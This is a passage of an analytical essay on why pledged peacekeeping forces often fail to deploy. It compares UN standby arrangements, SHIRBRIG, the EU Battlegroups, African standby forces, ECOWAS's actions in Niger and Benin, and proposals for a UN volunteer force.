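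A smaller force would be easier to fund if a major payer withheld its share. If the force cost a hypothetical $500 million a year, a complete American refusal to pay would leave a gap of about $131 million. A few willing governments could cover that gap much more easily than the present debt, and the Assembly could build up a reserve in good years. However, the UN's existing peacekeeping reserve is a discouraging precedent, because the Assembly created it in 1992 with $150 million, enough to run today's operations for about eleven days.

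Funding the force from the regular budget would make it harder for governments to withhold payment for the force alone, but they could still do it. The Soviet Union, for example, deducted the cost of repaying the Congo bonds from its regular dues. The surest protection would be to collect the money years in advance, but governments would then have to make the same early and lasting commitment that they have refused to make with troops.

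## Forces pledged in advance but kept at home

Governments have been more willing to make conditional standby pledges. A state might pledge to provide an infantry battalion within thirty days, but it can still refuse when a crisis comes.

A unit listed as ready may therefore never arrive. Its government has to agree, and in some countries so does parliament. The army may have sent the unit elsewhere since the pledge. The unit may also lack vehicles, radios, or the ships and aircraft to carry it. The thirty days usually cover only military preparation, so any time the government spends deciding is extra.

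An organisation can collect more pledges than it needs, so that one country can replace another. This works when governments refuse for unrelated reasons, such as an election in one country and a budget cut in another. Suppose that nineteen governments each have a one-in-five chance of agreeing to send troops, and that they decide independently. The chance that all nineteen refuse is:

0.8^19 ≈ 0.014, or about 1.4 per cent.

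In 1994 all nineteen governments with standby commitments to the UN refused to reinforce its mission in Rwanda. Either each government was very unlikely to agree from the start, or the same features of the crisis deterred them all. In both cases, more pledges of the same kind would probably have helped very little.

### The Standby Arrangements System

Boutros-Ghali proposed standby arrangements in *An Agenda for Peace* in 1992, and the UN began collecting offers soon afterwards. The UN Joint Inspection Unit (1995), which audits the UN and its agencies, reported that about 72,000 personnel were on offer in May 1995. That was roughly the number of peacekeepers the UN then had in the field.

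Most of these offers were vague. By mid-June 1995, according to Scheffer, 44 states had said they were willing to take part, but only 30 had listed what they could provide. Ten had supplied the technical data the UN needed to plan transport, such as the volume of their equipment. Only Jordan and Denmark had signed a memorandum setting out the legal details. The United States had sent a list of capabilities, such as airlift and medical support, but said the list implied no prior commitment.

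The system was still new when the Security Council decided on 17 May 1994, nearly six weeks into the genocide in Rwanda, to enlarge the UN mission there to 5,500 troops. None of the nineteen governments that had pledged forces agreed to contribute. Several African governments did offer soldiers, but many of the soldiers lacked equipment, and the mission reached full strength only in the autumn, after the genocide was over.

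The nineteen governments broke no agreement, because their offers were conditional. Jordan signed its memorandum only on 5 January 1995 (United Nations, 2001), and even a signed memorandum left the final decision to the government. The nineteen governments could also point out that the system covered only peacekeeping, whereas Rwanda in May 1994 had a civil war and a genocide under way.

A second request, late in 1994, weakens that defence a little. The killing in Rwanda had ended, and the UN asked for troops to protect refugee camps across the border in Zaire. The countries on the standby list were again unwilling to send them. But men who had taken part in the genocide controlled many of the camps, so this wasn't an ordinary peacekeeping task either.

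In January 1995 a delegate told the Security Council that his government still believed in standby forces, despite "the huge gap between availability in theory and availability in practice" (UN Security Council's *3492nd meeting (Resumption 1)* (1995)). Laegreid, writing on the Rwanda mission, points out that the standby list still gave UN officials a clearer overview of the troops and equipment they might get.

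By 2000 the list had grown to almost 150,000 people from 87 countries. But a panel that reviewed UN peace operations that year, led by the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi, found that governments refused requests for military units far more often than they agreed. The panel wanted groups of states to form brigade-sized forces together. According to a United Nations summary, these forces were meant to let the UN deploy fully within 30 days to monitor a ceasefire between states, and within 90 days after a civil war.

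### Inspected units

The current successor is the Peacekeeping Capability Readiness System, which the UN launched in 2015. UN officials now inspect the units to address the problem of poor information. A pledge is at level 1 once a government has registered the required details. At level 2, a UN team has visited, and the unit should be ready within 180 days. At level 3, it should be ready within 120 days. At the highest level, called rapid deployment, the UN has verified that troops and equipment are available, and the government has agreed to a 60-day limit.

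Under the United Nations' *Guidelines on the Rapid Deployment Level of the Peacekeeping Capability Readiness System*, the 60 days run from the UN's formal request until the unit is ready to leave its port, and don't include the journey. The guidelines also provide for reimbursing governments for units at this level, so governments don't bear the whole cost of keeping them on standby.

In December 2016 seven units were at the rapid level, and the UN hoped to have a whole brigade there in 2017, according to the United Nations' *Uniformed Capability Requirements for UN Peacekeeping* (2016). The plan, which came to be called the Vanguard Brigade, was still being revised more than five years later, according to the UN Department of Peace Operations' *Current and Emerging Uniformed Capability Requirements for United Nations Peacekeeping* (2022). The United Nations' *What we do*, an undated page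 about the system, gives a figure of 14 units with almost 3,000 personnel.

That page also states that every unit deployed to UN peacekeeping since 2019 came from the system. But a government now has to register a unit before it can join a mission, so the figure is weak evidence that governments honour their pledges when they would prefer not to. The number of requests they turned down would be more useful.

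Thirteen units have deployed from the rapid level to missions in the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Abyei (a region that Sudan and South Sudan both claim) and elsewhere. This is a better record than the old system had in Rwanda. But the Security Council has created no large new peacekeeping mission since 2014, so the UN has used these units only to reinforce or replace other units in places that contributors already knew.

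The reserve is also small. The United Nations' *Uniformed Capability Requirements Paper June 2026* (2026) reports that existing missions have all the units they need, but that choosing one infantry battalion for the Congo leaves "important gaps" in infantry and aviation at the rapid level. In its discussion of police, the paper adds that 89 per cent of current pledges come from English-speaking countries, though two of the major missions are in French-speaking ones.

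### SHIRBRIG

Most units on the first standby list had never worked together. In 1995 Denmark proposed a complete brigade, formed by countries whose forces could already cooperate or were likely to learn how. Austria, Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Sweden founded the Stand-by High Readiness Brigade (SHIRBRIG) in December 1996, and other countries joined later.

The plan was for 4,000 to 5,000 soldiers, ready to leave within 15 to 30 days and stay for up to six months. A small permanent staff near Copenhagen did the planning, while the soldiers stayed in their own countries. Members pledged more units than a single brigade needed because each government could opt out of any operation.

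The brigade first deployed after the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea. The Security Council authorised a force of up to 4,200 in September 2000. According to the International Peace Institute, SHIRBRIG provided the framework of the force's headquarters and the core of its troops. Patrick Cammaert, the Dutch general who led the brigade, became the UN force commander. The Netherlands and Canada jointly supplied an infantry battalion, and Denmark supplied a headquarters company.

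Argentina and Romania opted out for financial reasons, according to WordDisk, a copy of the Wikipedia article on the brigade. The large pool of units worked as intended, since Argentina's shortage of money did not affect the Dutch marines. The main units arrived in November and December, later than the stated 15 to 30 days. Part of the delay came from the Dutch parliament, which wanted assurances about safety because Dutch peacekeepers had failed to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica in Bosnia five years earlier.

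This mission suited the brigade unusually well. Two governments had agreed to stop fighting and wanted UN troops between their armies, so the brigade was unlikely to have to fight. SHIRBRIG's contingents left after six months, as planned, and other countries replaced them.

The brigade never again supplied the core of a force. In 2003 it helped West African states plan an operation in Côte d'Ivoire, and it set up an interim headquarters for the UN in Liberia. Its staff also served in the UN mission in Sudan. An officer who joined the brigade as these staff were returning from Sudan wrote on the Austrian army's website that the UN had signalled concern about their departure. For 2006 to 2010 the brigade's members aimed to guarantee only planning staff, a headquarters company and a security company. Anything more would depend on what governments offered at the time.

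SHIRBRIG stopped operating on 30 June 2009. In their public statement, SHIRBRIG (2008), the members cited changes in peacekeeping and in the UN's needs, their own pressing commitments to other operations, and other forums better equipped to support the UN. Several members did have troops in Afghanistan with NATO and took turns on standby for the European Union.

Danish officials would deny that closing the brigade showed a weaker commitment to UN peacekeeping, according to Jakobsen (2016). They also count Denmark's contributions to UN-authorised NATO operations as support for the UN. Their position is consistent, but the effect on the UN was much the same as if Denmark's commitment had weakened, because the troops had gone to operations that NATO commanded.

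Koops (2011), in *Das Ende der multinationalen UN-Eingreiftruppe (SHIRBRIG)*, calls the brigade the most successful attempt so far to come close to the ideal of a UN army. He advised its commander during its last months, so he knew it well and may have been sympathetic to it. Even so, he attributes its failure to many institutional, structural and political problems. Training together had made the units easier to combine, but each government still decided separately whether to send them.

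### The EU Battlegroups

In 2003, as part of a European force, France sent troops to the Congolese town of Bunia within days of an EU decision. They held the town until UN reinforcements came. EU governments modelled the Battlegroups on this operation, and the Battlegroups became fully operational in January 2007.

A Battlegroup is a reinforced battalion of about 1,500 troops. Two were supposed to be on duty at any time, each for six months, though governments sometimes provided only one. The troops were to start arriving within ten days of an EU decision to launch an operation. They could stay for thirty days, or up to 120 if resupplied.

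All EU governments have to approve an operation, although a member may abstain without blocking it. The countries supplying the troops must then get any approval their own laws require. They also pay most of the cost, because the common EU fund has covered only a limited list of expenses, such as headquarters. A country on duty when a crisis breaks out therefore pays far more than one whose turn came six months earlier.

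In late 2008, the UN asked the EU to send a force to the eastern Congo until peacekeeping reinforcements arrived. The EU Battlegroups on duty were British and German-led, and both governments opposed sending them. Britain still had large forces in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Another chance came in the Central African Republic at the end of 2013, when Britain led the only Battlegroup on duty and again opposed using it. A few weeks later, EU governments agreed to send a different force, but they took until June 2014 to assemble about 700 troops, fewer than half as many as a Battlegroup has. Some European governments were willing to act, but they were not the ones on duty.

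In March 2022 EU governments agreed to build a larger Rapid Deployment Capacity, which the EU declared operational in 2025. It can have up to 5,000 troops, drawn from Battlegroups, which are now on duty for a year, and from other units that governments have listed. Planners choose units to suit the task, so the force need not be a light infantry battalion every time. Governments also agreed to share more of the costs, but all of them must still approve an operation.

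### Standby forces in Africa

The African Union (AU), whose members include every African state, agreed in 2002 to create an African Standby Force. It consists of five regional forces of up to about 5,000 people each, including police and civilians. The AU set deployment deadlines of 14 days for an intervention against genocide, 30 days for simpler missions and 90 days for complex peacekeeping. It planned to have the force ready by 2010 but declared it fully operational only in 2016.

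No single government can veto a deployment. The AU's Peace and Security Council has fifteen elected members, who try to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority. An intervention against genocide without the host state's consent needs approval from the Assembly of heads of state, which can also decide by two-thirds. Money is harder to find: the contributing states pay at first, and the AU is then supposed to take over, largely with donors' help. In December 2023 the UN Security Council agreed to consider paying up to 75 per cent of the cost of AU operations, case by case.

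The AU has never deployed the five forces as one continental force. It found contributors separately for its missions in Darfur from 2004 and Somalia from 2007. But regional organisations have used their own standby forces, and these cases are the main exceptions to the common claim that such forces never deploy.

| Force | Planned size | Stated readiness | Use | Who pays | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
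| UN rapid deployment level | 14 units, almost 3,000 people | 60 days from the UN's request | 13 units, mainly to reinforce missions | The home state, with some reimbursement; the UN after deployment | The Security Council, then each government |
| SHIRBRIG | 4,000–5,000 | 15–30 days | Core of the Ethiopia–Eritrea force; staff in other missions | The home state; the UN after deployment | The Security Council, then each government |
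| EU Battlegroups | Two of about 1,500 | 10 days from the EU's decision | None as a Battlegroup up to 2025 | Mostly the states on duty | All EU governments, then each contributor |
| EU Rapid Deployment Capacity | Up to 5,000 | Days for a Battlegroup, longer for other units | Exercises from 2023 | Contributors, with more shared costs | As for the Battlegroups |
| African Standby Force | Five regional forces of up to about 5,000 | 14–90 days, depending on the task | Regional parts only | Contributors, the AU and donors | The AU, by two-thirds if necessary, then each contributor |
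| West African standby force | About 5,000 | As for the African force | Ordered for Niger in 2023 but not sent; elements sent to Benin in 2025 | Contributors, the regional bloc and donors | The bloc's heads of state or its security council, then each contributor |

### The threat against Niger

West Africa's standby force belongs to the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). On 26 July 2023 the presidential guard in Niger overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum. Four days later ECOWAS gave the officers a week to restore him, but they ignored the deadline. On 10 August the ECOWAS heads of state ordered the activation of the standby force. Army chiefs met the following week and announced that they had chosen a secret date for the attack, but no troops entered Niger.

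Nigeria would have had to supply much of the force. Its president, Bola Tinubu, chaired ECOWAS and favoured pressure on the officers, but the Nigerian Senate urged him to use diplomacy, and politicians in the north, which borders Niger, opposed a war. The military governments of Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on Niger as an attack on themselves. The officers also held Bazoum prisoner and could have killed him. In February 2024 ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions while Bazoum was still in custody.

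ECOWAS reached a collective decision, gave an order and set a date, so its decision rule did not cause the failure to act. ECOWAS did not carry out the order because the governments that would have done the fighting changed their minds or could not get support at home.

### Mozambique and Benin

In March 2021 Islamist insurgents in northern Mozambique attacked the town of Palma, close to a large gas project. On 23 June the Southern African Development Community (SADC), the regional bloc, approved what it formally called a Standby Force mission. Its troops began to deploy on 15 July, nearly four months after the attack and almost four years after the insurgency began. Part of the delay came from Mozambique's government, which had long been reluctant to accept foreign troops.

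Rwanda, which doesn't belong to SADC and had made no standby pledge to it, arrived first. Its 1,000 soldiers and police landed on 9 July under an agreement with Mozambique's government, and in August they helped the Mozambican army retake the port of Mocímboa da Praia. SADC had planned to send almost 3,000 troops but never reached that number. South Africa contributed the most. The SADC mission left in July 2024, when it was short of money and some of its member countries were also fighting in the Congo.

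The Mozambique mission counts as a deployment of a standby force, since SADC used that framework and gave it that name. It is weaker evidence that advance pledges work, because governments decided what to send only in the summer of 2021, and a country outside SADC that had made no pledge deployed faster.

The troops came much sooner in Benin. On 7 December 2025, soldiers appeared on state television and claimed to have removed President Patrice Talon. At Talon's request, Nigerian jets attacked the mutineers at the television station and at a military camp near Cotonou's airport. The same day, ECOWAS ordered the immediate deployment of parts of its standby force, from Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana (SaharaReporters' *ECOWAS Deploys Immediate Standby Force To Benin After Failed Coup Attempt* (2025)). The chair of the heads of state gave the order after consultations through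 the bloc's Mediation and Security Council, according to GhanaWeb's *ECOWAS deploys standby force to Benin following attempted coup* (2025).

The standby force's contribution is less clear. *ECOWAS Takes Action, Sends Message to Thwart Benin Coup* (2026), in the American military's ADF Magazine, credits the force with defeating the coup. But DW's *Benin* (2025) reported the deployment alongside Talon's statement that the situation was "totally under control". The air strikes were more important, and Nigeria could have carried them out without ECOWAS, since Benin's government had asked for them. Most of Benin's army also stayed loyal. The foreign soldiers probably helped secure the result and deter another attempt.

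Up to 2025, the EU Battlegroups had never deployed, and neither had the African Standby Force as a continental force. SHIRBRIG and the West and southern African forces did deploy. Many units that served in a Battlegroup also went to Afghanistan, Mali or elsewhere before or after their turn on standby.

### Comparing the explanations

The usual explanation for the EU's record, its need for unanimity, can't be the whole answer. The Security Council had already approved the larger mission in Rwanda when nineteen governments refused to join it, and ECOWAS had already ordered its force into Niger. A unanimity rule doesn't always prevent deployment either. NATO has one too, but in February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, it decided to send parts of its Response Force to eastern Europe, and French and Belgian troops soon arrived in Romania. The troops were there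 to defend an ally, which every member had an interest in doing.

The cost to whichever country is on duty may explain why other Europeans went instead of the British in the Central African case of 2013. But Britain also disliked EU military operations in general, so cost may not have been the real reason for its objection. NATO members also mostly pay for their own troops, and they still sent them in 2022. In Rwanda the UN would have reimbursed contributors at its usual rates, but none of the nineteen governments offered troops. Reimbursement may matter more to states that want to take part but can't afford to, which is how Argentina and Romania described their position on Ethiopia and Eritrea. The cost explanation will look even weaker if the EU's new capacity goes unused even though governments now share more of the costs.

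How well the force suited the crisis explains more. SHIRBRIG deployed to a ceasefire between two armies, the task its founders had in mind. The UN's standby list was for peacekeeping, while Rwanda needed protection from mass killing. But a suitable EU Battlegroup was available for the Central African Republic, and Britain still said no to using it. The EU later sent a smaller force of a similar kind to protect part of the capital.

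The remaining explanation is lack of will, but it is circular if the only evidence for it is that the government didn't send troops. Testing it requires independent evidence of how much the government cared about the crisis and how dangerous it expected the operation to be.

Niger and Benin provide such a test. Both border Nigeria, which was the leading military power and had the same president in both cases. The decision rules and funding sources were also the same. Nigeria's interests don't explain the difference very well, since it shares a much longer border with Niger than with Benin and worried about jihadist groups in both.

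The biggest difference was the expected risk. In Niger the army had united behind the coup, the president was a prisoner and two neighbouring governments promised to fight. In Benin the president was free and asked for help, and there were few mutineers. Guinea-Bissau, where soldiers had seized power less than two weeks earlier, fits the same pattern. The Soufan Center's *Putschists in West Africa* (2025) contrasts ECOWAS's responses to the two coups. ECOWAS already had a small force in Guinea-Bissau, but the coup there had succeeded, and reversing it would have meant fighting the country's army.

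The comparison between Niger and Benin is imperfect. Obasi suggests in *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria*, an International Crisis Group analysis, that Tinubu wanted to repair the damage that the failure in Niger had done to his standing. He may have acted more boldly in 2025 because he had backed down in 2023. He also sent the jets first and got the Senate's approval two days later, whereas in 2023 he had asked beforehand.

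Even so, the standby force, led by the same Nigerian government both times, stayed at home when war was likely in Niger and deployed to Benin when success was nearly certain. Nigeria could choose differently because its pledge was conditional. A binding promise would have covered Niger as well as Benin, and Nigeria's Senate would have had good reason to reject it.

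## Proposals for a UN volunteer or rapid-reaction force

Several plans since 1948 have proposed that the UN recruit and employ individual soldiers itself, because a government that can withhold its own army could not withhold soldiers who work for the UN. Kaysen and Rathjens point out in *The case for a UN force* that Security Council members in effect vote twice on each operation, first on the resolution and then when they decide whether to supply troops, equipment and money. If the UN had its own soldiers, it could send them after the first vote.

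### Trygve Lie's guard

Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, made the earliest official proposal during the Arab-Israeli war of 1948. The Security Council had ordered a truce it could not enforce. In a speech at Harvard that summer, Lie asked for a small guard force that the Secretary-General would recruit and the Council could use for jobs such as stopping the factional fighting in Jerusalem. He argued that even a small force would command respect because it would have the UN's authority behind it.

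The speech attracted public attention but no support from governments, according to Brian Urquhart in The New York Review of Books. That autumn Lie formally proposed a guard of 800. South Africa worried about the expense, and the Soviet Union argued that the guard's cost might exceed the UN's whole annual budget (Herro 2018). The Soviet claim is hard to believe for a force that small. Lie then gave up the military part of the plan. In 1949 the General Assembly approved a Field Service of up to 300 people to drive vehicles, run radios and guard property for UN missions. This non-combat service still exists.

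### The plans of 1992 to 2006

In *An Agenda for Peace* (1992), Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali recommended "peace-enforcement units" to restore ceasefires that the parties had accepted and then broken. The units would have been more heavily armed than peacekeepers and made up of troops who had volunteered for the task. But the troops would still have belonged to national armies, so a government could have held them back.

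The word "volunteer" caused confusion even at the time, and General Olusegun Obasanjo, a former Nigerian head of state, wanted to drop it. He predicted that in some poor countries the entire army would volunteer to escape conditions at home, while an important rich country might produce no volunteers. His comments appeared in the same collection as those of Oakley, a former American envoy to Somalia.

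By January 1995 Boutros-Ghali had become more cautious. In his *Supplement to An Agenda for Peace*, which Scheffer quotes, he said it would be "folly" for the UN to try to build its own enforcement capacity while it was so short of resources. He now proposed a rapid reaction force for emergency peacekeeping, made up of national battalions that would stay in their own countries but train to the same standard, use compatible radios and exercise together.

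Urquhart had gone further in June 1993. He wanted the UN to recruit its own soldiers and train them both to negotiate and to fight. They would confront militias early in a conflict, but would not normally fight national armies or replace ordinary peacekeepers. Because building the force would take time, he suggested starting with volunteers from national armies, serving for limited periods with their armies' permission. Governments could therefore still have refused to release soldiers, at least until the permanent force was ready.

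In April 1995, a year after the genocide in Rwanda began, the Dutch government proposed a brigade of individually recruited soldiers who would hold the ground until regular peacekeepers arrived. Canada was studying the same problem. Scheffer, writing before the Canadian study was finished, described its idea as a standing "Vanguard Force", but the final version, in September 1995, relied on national units on standby.

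Kaysen and Rathjens first published their plan in 1995, through the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. It called for a volunteer force, which they compared to the French Foreign Legion. In 2006 Urquhart and others proposed a UN Emergency Peace Service of soldiers, police and civilians. Lee reported 12,000 soldiers in *At the UN, a Commando Unit to Quickly Stop Genocide is Proposed*. Herro gives a total of around 15,000, including the police and civilians.

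In the table, a dash marks details that Scheffer's account of the Dutch and Canadian plans does not include.

| Plan | Who the soldiers are | Size | Main tasks | Command | Response time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace-enforcement units, 1992 | National units of volunteers | Not set | Restore broken ceasefires | The Secretary-General, once the Council authorises it | On call; no deadline | None given |
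| Urquhart's force, 1993 | UN volunteers | About 5,000 | Confront militias early in a conflict | The Secretary-General day to day, under the Council | Immediate; no deadline | $380 million a year |
| Rapid reaction force, January 1995 | National battalions | Not set | Emergency peacekeeping | Not spelled out | High readiness; no deadline | None given |
| Dutch brigade, April 1995 | UN volunteers | A brigade | Preventive deployment, first stage of peacekeeping, enforcement, humanitarian emergencies | — | Immediately after a Council decision | — |
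| Canadian vanguard, September 1995 | National units | Up to 5,000 | First stage of an operation | — | Short notice | — |
| American Academy force, 1995 | UN volunteers | 15,000, of whom 10,600 could deploy | Anything between watching a truce and fighting a war | The Secretary-General, under the Council | Quick; no deadline | $1.25–1.5 billion a year |
| Emergency Peace Service, 2006 | UN volunteers | 12,000 soldiers, plus police and civilians | Prevent atrocities, protect civilians | The UN | 48 hours | $2 billion to start, then $900 million a year |

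The case for a volunteer force depends on four claims all being roughly true: that troops who arrive early can stop a conflict while it is small, that troops borrowed from member states usually arrive late, that governments will risk volunteers where they won't risk their own soldiers, and that a few thousand volunteers are enough.

### Early arrival and borrowed troops

The claim that UN troops arrive late is the easiest to defend. In Cambodia, they deployed eight months after the 1991 peace agreement, and many were badly equipped and undisciplined, according to Kaysen and Rathjens. The standby lists have not reliably prevented such delays.

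Britain thought national armies could deploy faster. It suggested that well-equipped countries with forces at high readiness deploy first and hand over to slower contributors later. This could work only when those well-equipped countries want to take part.

A volunteer force could still face delays because it would need transport. Kaysen and Rathjens thought that buying the force its own long-distance aircraft and ships would be too expensive, so it would depend on the United States. Washington could then keep the force from deploying by withholding planes, even after voting for the operation. The UN could reduce this dependence by hiring commercial aircraft, though few airlines would want to land where there was fighting.

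The benefit of arriving early is harder to show. Kaysen and Rathjens argue that several thousand good volunteers in Somalia in early 1992 could plausibly have secured the delivery of aid in less than a year, without the American marines. Gareth Evans, then Australia's foreign minister, had already questioned such claims in his reply to Urquhart in The New York Review of Books. The American-led coalition in Somalia had needed tens of thousands of troops just to deal with the militias' armed trucks, and the mission in Cambodia had needed 16,000 with no enforcement role. He did not see how 5,000 could have made a difference in either country, even if they had arrived much earlier.

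In the same set of replies, Field Marshal Lord Carver, a former head of Britain's armed forces, cautioned that an intervention force may in effect reinforce the weaker side and discourage it from coming to terms. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought the main trouble in Bosnia was a lack of decisions, which no force could have supplied.

Kaysen and Rathjens wanted a volunteer force, but after reviewing Yugoslavia, Somalia, Cambodia and Rwanda, they concluded that it would have made much difference by itself in few, if any, of these cases, with Rwanda as a possible exception. Their support for the force makes this conclusion a strong warning against expecting too much from speed.

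### Risking other people's soldiers

Kaysen and Rathjens see the greatest advantage of volunteers as governments' greater willingness to send them where casualties are likely. They cite France, which they consider more willing than any other advanced industrial state to join dangerous peace operations. France relies largely on its Foreign Legion for these operations. But it also had bases, allies and old colonial ties in Africa, so its willingness may have had little to do with who served in the legion.

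A volunteer force might also create a new problem for governments. Sadruddin Aga Khan, a former UN High Commissioner for Refugees, suspected that the real obstacle was fear that the force would compel the Council to act in crises it preferred to ignore. Scheffer worried instead that it might tempt the UN to become a global policeman that the Council would struggle to control. Both could be right, since a government that can no longer say it lacks troops loses an excuse for staying out of a war, whether or not the war is worth fighting.

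Countries where the force might be sent have more to fear. Herro lists China, India, Cuba and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, as defenders of the older rule that peacekeepers need consent and shoot only in self-defence. Other critics expect powerful states to use the force for neo-colonial ends. Within a year of his proposal, Urquhart acknowledged in The New York Review of Books that many saw a standing volunteer force as "a harbinger of interventionism and supranationalism".

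Advocates answer that only the Security Council could send the force, and that any permanent member could veto a deployment. This answer works well for those five members and the countries they protect, but much less well for a government with no seat on the Council and no powerful ally. The Harvard scholar Stanley Hoffmann suggested adding permanent members without vetoes and balancing the nationalities in the force. The UN could arrange balanced recruitment fairly easily, but enlarging the Council would require a Charter amendment.

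Dick Leurdijk, who worked on the Dutch plan, said that because the force would still need the Council's authorisation, the idea "just takes us full circle, back to the question of national interests". Volunteers therefore help only when the Council wants to act but no country wants to send troops.

Even a volunteer force would not have kept governments' own people entirely out of danger, because Urquhart expected UN members to provide air, naval and other military support if the force needed it. He saw a sign of progress in Bosnia, where UN commanders could call on NATO aircraft in February 1994, and the threat and limited use of air strikes broke the siege of Sarajevo for a time. But the pilots served in national air forces, so their governments still had to decide whether to risk their own people.

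Oakley did not want the UN to promise that larger forces would come to the rescue. If a small force failed to bring substantial improvement, he thought the UN should feel free to leave, keep sanctions in place and perhaps protect the refugees. Urquhart called the suggestion valuable and new to him. It would limit the UN's commitment, but a militia that knew about this policy could drive the force out just by making its first few months difficult. The American withdrawal from Somalia soon showed how effective that tactic could be.

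### Numbers, costs and the second crisis

The plans look cheap or expensive largely because their estimates cover different people. Urquhart estimated $380 million for 5,000 soldiers, or $76,000 each, assuming that governments would sell surplus equipment below cost. Kaysen and Rathjens estimate between $83,000 and $100,000 per person. The running costs of the Emergency Peace Service come to $75,000 for each of its 12,000 soldiers. These figures are fairly close, although they are in prices from different years.

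Evans said that 5,000 combat soldiers would normally need another 15,000 or so people in support. At Urquhart's own rate, the whole force would cost:

20,000 × $76,000 ≈ $1.5 billion a year.

Evans estimated the cost at well over $1 billion. He added that up to half of the core force would be unavailable much of the time because troops need rest and rotation.

Carl Conetta and Charles Knight, two American defence analysts, reached a similar conclusion about rotation from the troop requests of UN commanders between 1992 and 1994. According to Kaysen and Rathjens, Conetta and Knight wanted to keep 15,000 troops in the field continuously and calculated that the UN would need 43,750 people and $3.5 billion a year to do so. Kaysen and Rathjens thought this was too much to ask of governments and proposed a force that could keep about 5,300 people in the field for long periods. It would have four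 infantry battalions, 37 light tanks, 36 scout helicopters and 32 artillery pieces, enough to frighten most militias but not to fight a serious army. They say they chose its size partly by guessing what the major powers would tolerate.

A single mission could tie up a force this small. American officials pictured it going to one crisis, staying for years and being unavailable for the next. Kaysen and Rathjens thought their force could manage two missions at once. They proposed a review no more than six months after each deployment. If the violence had died down, ordinary peacekeepers would take over, and some of the force's headquarters staff would stay on to brief them. If it had not, the Council would have to send larger national units or withdraw.

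The handover brings back the problem that volunteers were supposed to solve, because governments would have to supply the replacements. Other countries did replace the Stand-by High Readiness Brigade in Ethiopia and Eritrea, but only to monitor a ceasefire. Replacements for troops under attack would be harder to find. Kaysen and Rathjens wanted at least six regional reserves of national units for this purpose, but admitted that the prospects were poor in Africa, where the need was greatest.

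Critics also ask what the soldiers would do between crises, since idleness could damage morale. Advocates reply that the volunteers could take over some ordinary peacekeeping, which would save the cost of borrowed troops. But a battalion patrolling a ceasefire line can't leave for an emergency at two days' notice, so the UN would have to give up some readiness to get the saving. Kaysen and Rathjens said that much of the spending on their proposed force would replace existing spending, but they still expected the UN's total peacekeeping bill to double to $5–6 billion once it had the force and a stronger headquarters.

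### Whether volunteers could fight together

Oakley supported a permanent UN force of up to 5,000, but thought it should consist of national battalions that countries supplied in turn. He called an army of assorted individuals "militarily unworkable". It would need the discipline and common doctrine of the French Foreign Legion or the US Marine Corps, which he thought would take the UN many years and a complete change in its way of thinking to produce. Marion Dönhoff, the publisher of the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, asked who would command the soldiers and what language they would speak.

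Anthony Parsons, a former British ambassador to the UN, used the Foreign Legion to argue the other way. He said that its soldiers, like the Gurkhas from Nepal who serve in the British army, fight well out of loyalty to their unit rather than to a nation. This shows that soldiers can fight for a country that isn't their own, but each force belongs to a single state, which provides its officers, courts and language of command. The UN would have to create or borrow all of these. Urquhart accepted that a force of individual volunteers might take a very long time to emerge.

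A volunteer force would remove one common weakness of UN operations. Its members would be UN employees, so they would not have to consult a national government before obeying an order, as the Italian contingent in Mogadishu did. Oakley disagrees with Kaysen and Rathjens about how hard the force would be to build. Nobody has tried to build one, so the military objection is still an untested prediction, though experienced people make it.

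### The Security Council's answer in 1995

The Council debated Boutros-Ghali's *Supplement* on 18 and 19 January 1995, nine months after the start of the genocide in Rwanda. All fifteen members took part, along with twenty-three other countries. Most were cautious even about his proposed force of national battalions, which would have required less of them than a volunteer army.

At the UN Security Council's *3492nd Meeting* (1995), Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador, said that setting aside national troops for this purpose alone might bring "high continuing costs at relatively little benefit". She preferred a headquarters team that could deploy quickly, a logistics unit for the start of a mission and contracts for air transport. Scheffer adds that the United States doubted whether the force's command would meet the American rules of 1994.

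David Hannay, speaking for Britain, said a separate force was not necessarily the most cost-effective or realistic way to deploy faster. He offered to send planners to New York to explain what Britain might provide. The next day, Foreign Office minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the key was to reduce delays in deploying national troops, especially by fixing shortcomings in logistics (UK Parliament, 1995). Japan also had doubts and emphasized faster deployment, according to Scheffer.

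France saw a real advantage in battalions that would always be available, but said the proposal had not settled their command, their financing or the agreements with governments. It did not want careful study of the idea to delay the standby system. Indonesia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, asked who would decide that an emergency existed and whether the country concerned would have to consent. These questions mattered because the movement included most of the UN's troop contributors and its members hosted most UN operations. Honduras, speaking for the Central American countries, supported the idea of a rapid reaction force but also wanted to know when the UN would use it.

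The Security Council gave its collective answer on 22 February in the *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (1995). It shared Boutros-Ghali's concern about the shortage of troops and encouraged him to keep studying ways to deploy faster, but it did not endorse his proposed force. Its "first priority" was to improve the existing standby arrangements, including transport and headquarters. It asked for a better database and for units that could work together, and called on more governments to join the system.

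The volunteer plans also failed. The UN's peacekeeping committee met that spring, as the Dutch proposal appeared, and asked only for careful study of a rapid reaction force, according to *Special Committee calls for careful study of 'rapid reaction force'*. Some of its members argued that using such a force in internal conflicts would erode state sovereignty. In December the UN Security Council again backed the standby arrangements. The following year, the Netherlands and Canada joined the Danish-led brigade of national units.

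### The campaign for an Emergency Peace Service

Herro attributes the failure of the 2006 plan partly to the lack of a government or UN body to champion it. She also finds that its promoters coordinated poorly, drew on too narrow a range of countries and failed to use the media to link the plan to the mass killing in Darfur, in western Sudan. She thinks similar weaknesses may help explain why earlier plans failed.

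That explanation is less convincing for the Dutch plan. A respected government backed it soon after the Rwandan genocide, but states still preferred to lend units they controlled. Better advocacy might have led governments to consider the Emergency Peace Service for longer, but it could not have removed the objections about sovereignty and cost that they had raised in 1995.

Herro finds some encouragement in the International Criminal Court, which states agreed to create in 1998 after decades of failed attempts. The court started work with the countries that chose to join, and China, Russia and the United States have stayed outside it. A volunteer force under the Security Council could not bypass those three countries, because any of them could veto every deployment.

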